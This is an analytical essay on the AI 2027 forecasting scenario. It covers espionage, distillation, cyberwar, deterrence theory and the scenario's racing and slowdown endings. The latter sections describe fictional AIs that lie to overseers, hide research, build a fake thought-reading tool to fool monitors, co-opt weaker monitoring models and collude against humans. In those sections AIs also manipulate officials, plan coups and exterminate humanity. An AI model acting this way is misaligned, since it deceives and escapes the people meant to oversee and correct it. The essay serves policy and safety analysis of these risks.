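After February, China can no longer get OpenBrain's weights, but for another six months it keeps receiving the company's algorithmic secrets, the methods that make models better or cheaper to train. Many are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and OpenBrain's employees socialize and live with people from other AI companies. The clearance checks in May miss one spy, who isn't a Chinese national. Before wiretaps expose the spy in August, China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

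Secrets are far smaller than weights. Dean compares one kilobyte of secrets a month with 2 terabytes of weights. He says the weights are about a million times larger, but his figures give a ratio of about two billion. Limiting how fast data can leave a datacenter does nothing to stop a leak that small. Dean assumed that the share of OpenBrain's well-informed employees leaking to China would peak at 1% in 2026, or about 20 people. He started from 0.5%, roughly the rate of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff.

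RAND has since extended its scale to such secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to obtain them. The experts consulted for the report rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The report's main remedy is compartmentalization, or giving each employee only the information needed for the job. This hampers research more than guarding a file does, because researchers make progress by talking to one another.

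Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also show why secrets are valuable to a country short of chips. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A method that halves the compute needed for training helps DeepCent as much as doubling its training chips. Stolen secrets can therefore ease the shortage directly, while Agent-2 needs chips to run before it can help DeepCent find such methods.

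Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so it requires neither the stronger model's weights nor a spy. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions, but American developers object when a competitor does it without permission.

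Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself, so DeepCent can't distil either. The best model it could distil is Agent-3-mini, which OpenBrain releases in July 2027. A company that stops releasing its best models therefore protects them from distillation, but it also gives a rival more reason to steal the weights.

### What is publicly known about real thefts

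As of late November 2026, no state was publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that none has. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and many state hackers remain undetected for years. RAND found at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. It does not attribute either leak to a state.

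Outsiders can't easily check how well American companies protect their weights, because the companies don't publish where they stand on RAND's scale. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the FAR.AI website, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. This is close to where AI 2027 puts OpenBrain in 2026, but it is only one person's estimate. SL5 is still at the research stage. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn it into a standard that companies could adopt, while companies' security teams try to improve protection without slowing development.

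International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) also provides some direct evidence of weakness. It reports that OpenAI's own agents got into the company's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. The incident suggests that an intruder who got inside OpenAI would have found ways to go further, but it doesn't show that an outside attacker could have done the same as the agents, which were already running inside the company.

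The clearest espionage case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while building AI companies in China. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* calls this the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI. Ding took technical documents, so his case resembles the leak of secrets in AI 2027 much more than the theft of weights.

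Attackers have also reached unfinished models through a supplier. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed a breach in October 2026. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports that hackers used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts and in some cases reached datasets and partly built models. A second attack, on October 24, came through a company that hosts Fireworks AI's servers, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Neither attack is known to have exposed a frontier model, but both show why RAND includes suppliers in its list.

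There are many more accusations of distillation. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities extracted from American models. They were building on a series of claims by the executive branch:

- In April, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models. He named no Chinese model and accepted that distillation can be legitimate, as The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports.
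- In July his office said that the Chinese company Moonshot may have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security.
- In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies based in China of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). DeepSeek and Moonshot were among them, as Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, notes.

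These accusations all come from American officials and legislators, who have an interest in attributing Chinese progress to copying. It is also hard to tell how much of that progress comes from distillation. According to Kratsios's memo, distilled models match the originals on selected benchmarks, so their scores may exaggerate their abilities. The accusations are still relevant to AI 2027 because they suggest that Chinese developers value access to American models enough to make great efforts to get it. They don't show that Chinese intelligence could steal the weights, or that China's leaders would order it to.

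Successful distillation might make such a theft less likely for now. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has said that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is as good as the models OpenAI and Anthropic currently offer. If he is right, China has little reason to risk a major operation to steal a model that Americans have already released. It would have much more reason if American companies began to keep their best models to themselves for months, as OpenBrain does.

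### Whether stolen weights go stale

One objection to the scenario is that a stolen model soon loses its value. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so China's copy is out of date almost immediately. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, while DeepCent is still learning to run Agent-2 efficiently. On this view, China uses up its one chance to steal a model, provokes retaliation and brings the US government into OpenBrain for a model that will be obsolete within months.

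But DeepCent uses Agent-2 mainly to develop better models, and it keeps that progress after Agent-2 is obsolete. In the earlier illustration, DeepCent gains an extra 1.5 months of ordinary progress from each month with Agent-2. By August its AIs give it a multiplier of 10, more than three times what Agent-2 gave OpenBrain in January. That multiplier isn't due to the theft alone, because by then DeepCent has trained the stolen model further and added what its spies learned about Agent-3.

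The size of the gain depends on how many chips DeepCent has for running Agent-2 and testing its ideas. If the chip shortage limited DeepCent's multiplier with Agent-2 to 2 instead of 3, the gain over six months would fall from nine months of progress to three. Faster American progress would also shorten the model's useful life. If that were two months instead of six, the gain would be three months even with a multiplier of 3. China might still prefer Agent-2 to Agent-1, but stealing either would then be harder to justify.

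If OpenBrain had instead paused in the spring of 2027, Agent-2 would have remained close to the best model in the world, and DeepCent could have kept using it to catch up. Stolen weights become outdated quickly only if the company that lost them keeps developing better models, which gives that company another reason not to pause.

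## Cyberattacks, strikes on datacenters and the case for striking first

In February 2027, the US president responds to China's theft of Agent-2 by authorizing cyberattacks on DeepCent to slow the Chinese project down. Sabotage on both sides grows over the following year. Both governments consider going further, but neither launches a physical attack, such as a missile strike, in either ending.

### What the two governments try and threaten

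The table lists the main coercive steps in the AI Futures Project's story.

| Date | Step | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | US cyberattacks on DeepCent | No serious immediate damage; both countries move forces around Taiwan |
| August 2027 | The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacenters physically | The US never carries it out |
| October 2027 | Opponents of a slowdown say it would cost the lead without a treaty or sabotage, probably by kinetic strikes | In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain slows down without either and loses its lead |
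| December 2027 (slowdown ending) | Each side hacks the other | Deadlock, though DeepCent loses about 25% of its speed |
| December 2027 (slowdown ending) | China considers war if it can't get a mutual slowdown | It gets no slowdown and does not attack |
| February 2028 (slowdown ending) | US cyberattacks on the CDZ | China's progress slows by 40% |
| February 2028 (slowdown ending) | China makes vague threats of war | The president races on; a deal in July averts war |
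| 2028 (racing ending) | Both countries build AI-designed weapons | A deal in 2029 ends the buildup |

The February attacks fail because DeepCent has cut the CDZ's outside connections and separated its teams from one another. Hackers can't reach such a site over the internet, so they have to attack through whatever still enters it. For early 2028, Kokotajlo and Lifland name the supply of new chips, the few people involved and the site's electricity as the most promising targets.

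An attack can also slow the other side down even if it fails. DeepCent works more slowly because it takes precautions, such as testing a dataset many times in case the Americans have poisoned it (altered it to damage any model trained on it). The 40% slowdown in February 2028 also includes the time China spends on defence.

Dean forecast how the cyberwar would go in the racing ending. He measured an AI's hacking ability by how long a top five-person team would need to do a task that the AI has a 50% chance of completing.

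| Date | OpenBrain's AI | DeepCent's AI | How much the US slows DeepCent | How much China slows OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 40% | 5% |

The 40% figure rests on little evidence. Dean asked ten people at a security forecasting session how many times better at hacking American AI would have to be for sabotage to add a month to the US lead within three months. Their combined answer was about 23. Dean counted a month gained in three as a slowdown of roughly a third. In the scenario, OpenBrain's advantage is 50 times by December 2027. Dean also tentatively expected defence to become stronger than offence during 2028.

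Even at 40%, sabotage does not decide the race in the racing ending. For December 2027, Dean gave OpenBrain a multiplier of 1,000 and DeepCent a multiplier of 200. Without attacks, these would be about 1,050 and 330, so OpenBrain would still be about three times as fast as DeepCent.

Sabotage may matter more in the slowdown ending. There, AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's multiplier at 200 and DeepCent's at 150 in February 2028. If DeepCent's figure already includes the 40% slowdown, as Dean's figures do, its multiplier would be 250 without the attacks, higher than OpenBrain's. That would be odd, because OpenBrain has five times as much compute and the story attributes its lead to that advantage. If 150 is the figure before sabotage, DeepCent's actual multiplier is 90.

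A physical attack would be easier for the United States than for China. By August 2027, most of China's AI compute is at a single site, the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), while OpenBrain has campuses across the United States. But the CDZ is at the largest nuclear power plant in the world and houses the project's researchers, so a strike could kill many civilians and might release radiation. The White House wants the Pentagon's plan for a strike only as a last resort if the American lead is in danger. When OpenBrain loses its lead in the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give it other companies' compute instead of ordering a strike.

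### Why a side that expects to fall behind may attack early

War is destructive and expensive, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they might fail. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to misrepresent them. They may also have a commitment problem, where a settlement would suit both sides now but at least one could not be trusted to keep it.

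A country that is falling behind in AI faces the commitment problem. Suppose, for illustration, that control over superintelligence is worth 100 to each country, that a war would decide who gets it, and that each side would lose 10 by fighting. China has a 40% chance of winning now but only 10% next year, because American AI will be further ahead.

| | China's chance of winning | Value of war to China | Value of war to the US | Most the US would give up to avoid war |
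|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40% | 40 − 10 = 30 | 60 − 10 = 50 | 50 |
| Next year | 10% | 10 − 10 = 0 | 90 − 10 = 80 | 20 |

If China's chances stayed at 40%, any settlement that gave it between 30 and 50 would be better for both countries than war. The United States might promise China 40. But next year, keeping that promise would leave the United States with 60, while breaking it and fighting would be worth 80. China can foresee this, so it won't believe any promise above 20. Fighting now is worth 30 to China, which is more than any promise the United States would keep.

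China has this motive whenever its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the fall is 30 points and the costs add up to 20. Several changes would remove the motive:

- **A slower shift in power.** If China expected a better than 20% chance next year, the United States could credibly promise it more than 30.
- **A worse chance now.** If an attack had less than a 30% chance of success, it would be worth less than the 20 that China might get by waiting.
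- **A costlier war.** If war cost each side more than 15, China would do better to accept the most the United States would concede next year.
- **Something that the United States can't take back.** It could add a concession worth more than 10 now to a promise of 20 next year, or both countries could accept a mechanism that enforces the settlement whoever is stronger.

Nuclear weapons can easily make war not worth fighting. A 5% chance of a nuclear exchange in which each country lost the full 100 would add 5 to each side's expected losses, bringing the total to 30. Any greater risk would remove China's motive. This assumes that China's leaders value winning the race no more than avoiding nuclear war. Leaders who expected to lose power anyway might accept a greater risk.

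The same rule helps explain why the story has many cyberattacks and no missile strikes. If each side loses only 2 from a covert attack, even a small expected shift in power justifies one. A strike on another nuclear power's territory brings far greater losses.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before a state develops superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. Political scientists often call such a war preventive, because the attacker fears a future shift in power, and keep "pre-emptive" for an attack meant to forestall one that seems imminent. The distinction matters for AI because a state could start a preventive war simply because it believes it will be weaker later, without any sign that its rival is about to attack.

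There is a historical reason for caution about this argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons in 1947, before it could build its own. Alexander considers the logic sound, but the United States did not attack, even though its leaders could have expected to lose their advantage. They may have thought the war would do too much damage, or they may have found the idea abhorrent.

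### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025, a month before AI 2027 came out, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They also expect governments to fear a rival's superintelligence, but think this fear could prevent a race. They argue that if a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, so a state that knows this has little reason to try.

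They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. A state could escalate through five steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly tamper with its weights, training data or chip production.
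3. Hackers openly attack the cooling systems of its datacenters or nearby power plants.
4. The state attacks the datacenters physically, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think is probably unnecessary.
5. The state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

In the numerical example, MAIM would prevent the shift in power. If the United States knows that China will wreck any project that would cut China's chances from 40% to 10%, it gains nothing by starting one. The same threat from the United States restrains China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) therefore treats MAIM as an alternative to racing, since mutual deterrence would slow both sides.

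Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is an imperfect parallel to nuclear deterrence, in which each side keeps weapons that could survive an attack and threatens to retaliate with them. Under MAIM, a state must find and disable a rival's project before it produces superintelligence, because retaliation might be impossible afterwards. MAIM therefore depends much more on good intelligence and quick decisions.

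### Objections to MAIM

A state may not know when to act, because satellites can show a large datacenter but not how much the AI inside it is speeding up research. Dean expected China to remove the last American source from its project in May 2027, and in AI 2027 the US catches China's last spy that August. Both governments would then have lost their best sources just as progress became fastest.

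Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think most AI companies are easy to spy on, since one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone could be enough. They add that a state could threaten sabotage to demand inspections, so it wouldn't have to depend on spies. Their point about spying fits the companies of 2025 better than it fits OpenBrain after its security improvements. Inspections could replace spies, but the two governments would have to agree on them early, which they never do in AI 2027.

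*Against racing to AGI* argues that if leading projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. The CDZ is such a project, though the US finds ways to slow it. OpenBrain's many campuses create a different difficulty, because disabling one leaves the others running.

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states develop more ways to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack so that they don't need missiles. Training runs often go wrong, so a victim may mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure. The slowdown ending gives this some support, since American hackers hamper even the CDZ. But a 40% slowdown only turns six months of work into ten. That delay would help a country that is already ahead but would not deter a determined rival from seeking superintelligence.

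Hardening also creates a commitment problem. If the US expects the CDZ to be invulnerable in a year, it has a reason to attack while it still can. China takes more than a year to build up the site, so the US has months to consider a strike. In the story, American leaders ask for a strike plan only in August, when the site is much better protected.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. OpenBrain's multiplier climbs steadily through 2027, with no obvious point at which ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance. If China set the limit at 10, which OpenBrain reaches in June, and took three months to confirm a breach and agree on a response, OpenBrain would have reached 50 by then. A lower limit would give China more time but might lead it to attack a project that was no threat.

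Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to agree on the escalation steps in advance, make their willingness to use them common knowledge, and distinguish threatening projects from datacenters that only serve consumers. The governments in AI 2027 do none of this. China's threats are vague, and the White House never announces the Pentagon's attack plan, so the plan can't deter China.

The most serious objection is that physical attacks could lead to nuclear war. To reduce the danger, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends using cyberattacks before missiles and building datacenters far from cities. Strikes on remote sites would kill fewer people, but the attacked country might still see a strike on its territory as the start of a wider war. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Hot war" ending, strikes on datacenters soon lead to a nuclear threat.

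AI could make this danger worse by weakening nuclear deterrence. In the racing ending, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine undersea drones that follow nuclear submarines and could attack them all at once. A country that feared losing its submarines this way would have a reason to use its missiles early. They also imagine small drones that spies could smuggle into a country and launch at datacenters from a few kilometres away, so a physical attack would not require ballistic missiles.

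### Why China never strikes in AI 2027

The commitment problem is most dangerous in the slowdown ending, in December 2027. OpenBrain has just lost its lead, so the two countries have similar models. But OpenBrain has five times as much compute as China, and AIs now do all the research on both sides, so China expects to fall further behind. The two governments have failed to agree on a slowdown, and China considers war but does nothing.

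AI 2027 explains why the president takes the risk but not why China lets him. He thinks that China may not fight and that, if it does, he can probably make a deal before the war turns nuclear. Kokotajlo and Lifland support the idea that China would consider war by citing a report that applies nuclear deterrence, to some extent, to AGI.

The rest of the story suggests some reasons for China's restraint. China would have to disable many American datacenters at once, while the US could destroy most of China's compute at a single site. China has also lost its last spy in OpenBrain, so it may be unsure how quickly it is falling behind. The fear of nuclear war could be enough by itself, as the numerical example suggests. In 2028, the AIs advising both governments prefer a deal because they can get more of what they want without a war, but this can't explain China's restraint in late 2027, when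 its leaders don't yet fully trust their AI.

Alexander, speaking only for himself, treats a Chinese attack as a real possibility. He writes that if the US were on track to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might have to choose between giving up and doing "something dramatic", such as launching kinetic strikes on American datacenters. He thinks that at best the danger would lead to a deal, but he leaves readers to judge how likely that is. The peaceful outcome in AI 2027 was therefore chosen from several that its writers took seriously, and it gives little reason to expect that a real Chinese government would hold back in the same position.

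## The racing and slowdown endings of AI 2027

Both endings start from the same Oversight Committee meeting in October 2027. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the racing ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members' votes.

| Date | Racing ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | OpenBrain makes quick fixes and keeps using Agent-4 | OpenBrain catches Agent-4 lying, shuts it down and builds Safer-1 |
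| November 2027 | Agent-5 starts work inside OpenBrain | OpenBrain gets other American companies' compute |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises senior officials | DeepCent has caught up |
| January–April 2028 | Both countries begin to arm | The president decides to race; Safer-4 is superintelligent |
| Mid-2028 | Officials nearly always do what Agent-5 recommends | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 agree on a deal |
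| 2029 | A peace deal puts Consensus-1 in charge | Robots and new medicines spread; poverty ends |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 kills humanity | China's government falls and a US-controlled world government forms |

### What becomes of Agent-4

In the racing ending, OpenBrain edits the written rules it trains its models to follow and briefly retrains Agent-4. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4's goals stay the same. Its main task is to design a successor, Agent-5, so it faces a problem its own developers failed to solve, which is how to give an AI the goals its designer intends. Agent-4 has many competing drives and does not know which it would keep. It puts that question off and builds Agent-5 around a single aim, making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 can do most of this research openly because it looks much like research on making Agent-5 obey OpenBrain.

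By November, Agent-4 understands its own workings well enough to rewrite much of itself as readable code, creating Agent-5. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies with a shared memory. Older models are supposed to monitor them, but Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5, and OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more for a weaker model. Agent-2 therefore does most of the monitoring, and Agent-4 sides with Agent-5 anyway. In the notes, the AI Futures Project adds that Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test case but reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

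In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first cuts off the memory that Agent-4's half a million copies share. The copies then have to communicate in English messages, all of which weaker models can read. They also have to keep up lies that Agent-4 told earlier. OpenBrain's alignment team collects these lies and uses them to train a lie detector. Several dozen outside specialists join the team, increasing its expertise about fivefold.

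The enlarged team then takes saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolates them and asks each one the same questions about its past research. Every version claims that the work is too complicated for humans, but when the researchers press for details, the versions contradict one another. The team concludes that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read the internals of AI models and has hidden this so that it can align the next model to itself. OpenBrain's leaders then shut it down. Agent-4 hides the same research in both endings, but it uses the research to create Agent-5 in the racing ending, while humans obtain it in the slowdown ending.

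OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in ordinary English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, because its training rewards much the same behaviour, but people can read its reasoning and would notice any serious plot. In his personal comments on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats this choice as decisive for humanity's fate. AIs that have to communicate in English never manage to coordinate a plot, and they invent good alignment methods while humans are still in control.

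### A slowdown of a few months

In the slowdown ending, hundreds of researchers use Safer-1 to test training methods and read its thoughts to see which goals each method produces. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so slowing down has set OpenBrain back about three months. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 with Safer-4, four months later than in the racing ending.

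The team also gives up some of its ability to check the models. Safer-3 has a more advanced design, and Safer-2 can follow its reasoning but humans can't. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, which runs as almost half a million copies at 40 times human speed. AIs have written most of the tests and arguments for its safety. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind, which was also the main argument against slowing down in October.

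DeepCent has the same problem and less expertise. Its leaders suspect that their model, DeepCent-1, is misaligned in the way Agent-4 was, but they can't slow down without falling further behind. They look for a quick way to align it without making it worse, and hundreds of experts claim to have one. The Chinese government picks a method that sounds convincing to everyone in the room. It fails, and the next model, DeepCent-2, schemes against China.

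Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, has since argued for a much longer delay. In Axios' *First look* (2026), he describes a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Compared with that plan, both endings of AI 2027 are races, though development slows briefly in one of them.

### The Oversight Committee's power after the vote

The slowdown ending also changes who runs American AI. In November 2027, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Its share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, as the White House planned in August. The rest of America's compute is in small clusters, is doing critical work or is too hard to secure.

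This depends on the other companies' consent. Their leaders accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they and many of their staff join OpenBrain. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act may also allow a more extreme version, a single project under direct government control. The legal power may exist, but it is less certain that five rival chief executives would give up their companies within weeks.

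The new Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Some of them fantasize about taking over the world, since an aligned superintelligence will do what someone tells it to do. An executive could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to him, for example, and have them pass that loyalty on to their successors. The committee adopts several rules against this:

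- The whole committee must approve any change to the AIs' written goals and rules.
- Orders that the committee has formally approved outrank orders from any individual leader.
- Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AIs, so nobody can secretly get help in plotting against the others.

Safer-1's readable reasoning also makes a secret loyalty harder to hide. These safeguards protect the committee's members from one another but do little to protect anyone else from the committee as a whole.

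In the racing ending, the committee's authority becomes merely formal. Agent-5 keeps the members from seeing any evidence that would make them stop the project. It shows them how much it could do for power plants, products and the military, and they give it more autonomy. From December, cabinet members, generals and leading members of Congress can talk to it directly, and most do so for hours every day. The AI Futures Project says December is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their own future.

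The AI Futures Project argues that none of this requires superhuman persuasion. The committee decided months earlier that Agent-4 was probably safe, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only three months behind, so an AI with the political skill of an ordinary corporate lobbyist could get the same result.

### Both endings lead to an arms buildup

In the racing ending's version of 2028, Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and DeepCent-2 tells Chinese leaders the same about the United States. Only DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two AIs have different goals but secretly agree to support each other against humans. The arms race helps both, since each government responds by giving its AI more weapons, factories and authority.

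The slowdown ending has an arms race even though OpenBrain's AI is aligned. In February 2028, the president asks Safer-3 for advice, and it describes three options. The United States could hold its AI back and let China overtake it, race until it can crush China, or make a deal that gives each country most of what it wants. The president chooses to race, a strategy the story sums up as "We win, they lose". Safer-3 has warned him that this could lead to nuclear war, but it still carries out the plan he chose.

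Both countries set up special economic zones, where AIs direct factory construction without the usual regulations. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion and can easily buy car factories. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Human workers install the machines while AIs watch through cameras and tell them where each part goes. Most of the robots go to factories and construction sites, but the Pentagon has first priority and many are weapons.

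In the racing ending, robot production reaches a million a month at the end of 2028. In the slowdown ending, production is projected in February 2028 to reach that rate by the middle of the year. OpenBrain's caution in October 2027 therefore changes the goals of the American AI directing the buildup without slowing the buildup itself.

### How Consensus-1 works

A peace deal ends the buildup in both endings. To solve the commitment problem, the AIs propose that a new AI called Consensus-1 should enforce the settlement, so that neither country has to trust the other's promises. The slowdown ending describes the process in the most detail:

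1. **Joint design.** The American and Chinese AIs design Consensus-1 together. Its top priority is to enforce the treaty, and later orders or retraining can't override this.
2. **Special chips.** They design chips that can run only Consensus-1 and that show any sign of tampering. Chip factories switch to making them.
3. **Staged replacement.** Each country replaces its old chips gradually under international inspection, and both should finish at about the same time. They can start with the most important chips.
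4. **Enforcement.** Once most of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wants to break the treaty must first defeat a large part of its own infrastructure.

The AI Futures Project gives the example of a country that breaks the treaty when 30% of the chips have been replaced. That country would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that Consensus-1 runs and all of its rival's infrastructure.

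The table extends this example on the simple assumption that a country's power depends on its chips. In the middle column, each country starts with 100 units. In the right-hand column, the United States starts with 500 and China with 100, because OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute in the slowdown ending.

| Chips replaced | Equal countries: treaty-breaker against opponents | Unequal countries: US as treaty-breaker against opponents |
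|---|---|---|
| None | 100 against 100 | 500 against 100 |
| 30% | 70 against 130 | 350 against 250 |
| 40% | 60 against 140 | 300 against 300 |
| 50% | 50 against 150 | 250 against 350 |
| 80% | 20 against 180 | 100 against 500 |

Between equally powerful countries, breaking the treaty becomes riskier with every chip replaced. Hiding some old chips doesn't help much, because a country's own treaty-bound systems have to search for them. But in the slowdown ending, the United States would outmatch its opponents until 40% of the chips had been replaced. In October 2028, three months after the deal, the new chips are still "a significant minority", so China is exposed for months unless the first chips replaced are important enough to shift the balance much sooner. In the story, the United States has no reason to break the treaty during this period because the deal already gives it nearly everything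 it wants.

### Why the same device saves humans in one ending

Consensus-1 enforces the bargain between the two sides, but humans may not know what that bargain is. Although inspectors can count chips and check them for tampering, they can't look inside Consensus-1 to confirm its goals, so they have to trust the AIs that designed it.

In the racing ending, Consensus-1's two designers, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, are both misaligned. The two governments believe that Consensus-1 has the goal of helping the United States, China and everyone else flourish, but it serves a genuine compromise between its designers' own goals, which they made to avoid a conflict. The Americans switch off Agent-5 in a public ceremony that looks like a victory for human control, but replacing it with Consensus-1 also removes any rival AI that could have resisted Consensus-1.

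In the slowdown ending, only DeepCent-2 is misaligned. It approaches Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge and admits that it cares nothing for China. It wants to gather power and do research forever, using resources in space. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so they get most of those resources and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow China's government in exchange for a few percent more of the resources. The two AIs write a decoy treaty for the public, and Consensus-1 enforces both the treaty and the secret agreement.

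Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Chinese leaders only about the decoy. A note by the AI Futures Project explains that American leaders couldn't easily warn their Chinese counterparts even if they wanted to. China would not trust a lie detector built by American AIs, and DeepCent-2 could sabotage a Chinese one to make the Americans appear to be lying.

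Consensus-1 therefore betrays China's leaders in both endings. It serves American leaders in the slowdown ending because one of its designers is loyal to them and has the stronger bargaining position. That outcome depends on whether the alignment work between October 2027 and April 2028 succeeded. If Safer-4 had been faking its loyalty, the White House would have received an equally reassuring report, and nobody could have retrained Consensus-1 afterwards.

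### The two futures

In the racing ending, the year after the deal looks like a success. Most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and people live on a generous basic income. Consensus-1 could turn on humans earlier but waits until it is almost certain to win. By early 2030, robots and factories have filled the economic zones and large parts of the ocean, and governments let them spread into areas where people live. About three months later, Consensus-1 decides that humans are in the way. It kills most of them with biological weapons and the survivors with drones, but keeps scans of their brains. The Earth fills with laboratories and datacenters. Consensus-1 also engineers human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of its work, because their approval satisfies drives that Agent-4 acquired in training.

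In the slowdown ending, the vice president is far behind in the US election in March 2028, when voters are angry about AI, but leads by five points in September. The committee gives both parties the same access to superhuman campaign advice, but this does not make the election entirely fair. In May, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI, which probably helps the vice president.

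In the slowdown ending, the Vice President wins the 2028 US presidential election, and robots, fusion power and new medicines spread quickly. Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup, which the AIs have planned for years, leads to elections. Other countries go through similar changes, and most of the world joins a federation that carries the United Nations' name but that the United States controls.

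AI 2027 leaves open who controls the United States. The committee commands the AIs, and sooner or later people will demand that it hand them over. Members who prefer to share power could warn Congress, which would have real influence as long as the committee was divided and no faction could use the AIs alone. Control might then pass from Congress to the public. Or the committee could keep its power, perhaps because some members fear that a superintelligent investigator would uncover their past crimes. Safer-4 could show them how to do this safely and nonviolently, much as it does in China. The struggle is probably settled in 2028, before the public knows about it.

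The summary of AI 2027 calls this ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover", though it says the members fortunately do mostly good with their power. The good outcome thus depends on the character of 10 to 20 people whom, apart from the president, nobody elected to hold that power. In their introduction to a 2026 podcast about the team's next scenario, Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power".

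### Does the race have to end in war, a deal or surrender?

AI 2027 predicts in its summary that the race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". Kokotajlo and his co-authors reason that the leading country will gain a decisive technological and military advantage, and that other countries will see this coming and push for an agreement. If those countries don't get one, they may fight rather than accept the leader's control.

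Neither ending fits these categories neatly. Both include a deal, but in the slowdown ending China surrenders through it. Chinese leaders sign what they think is a peace treaty and lose control of their country two years later. In the racing ending, both governments surrender to their AIs without knowing it. The prediction assumes that governments understand what they are agreeing to and that somebody controls the AIs, but in each ending at least one government is wrong about both.

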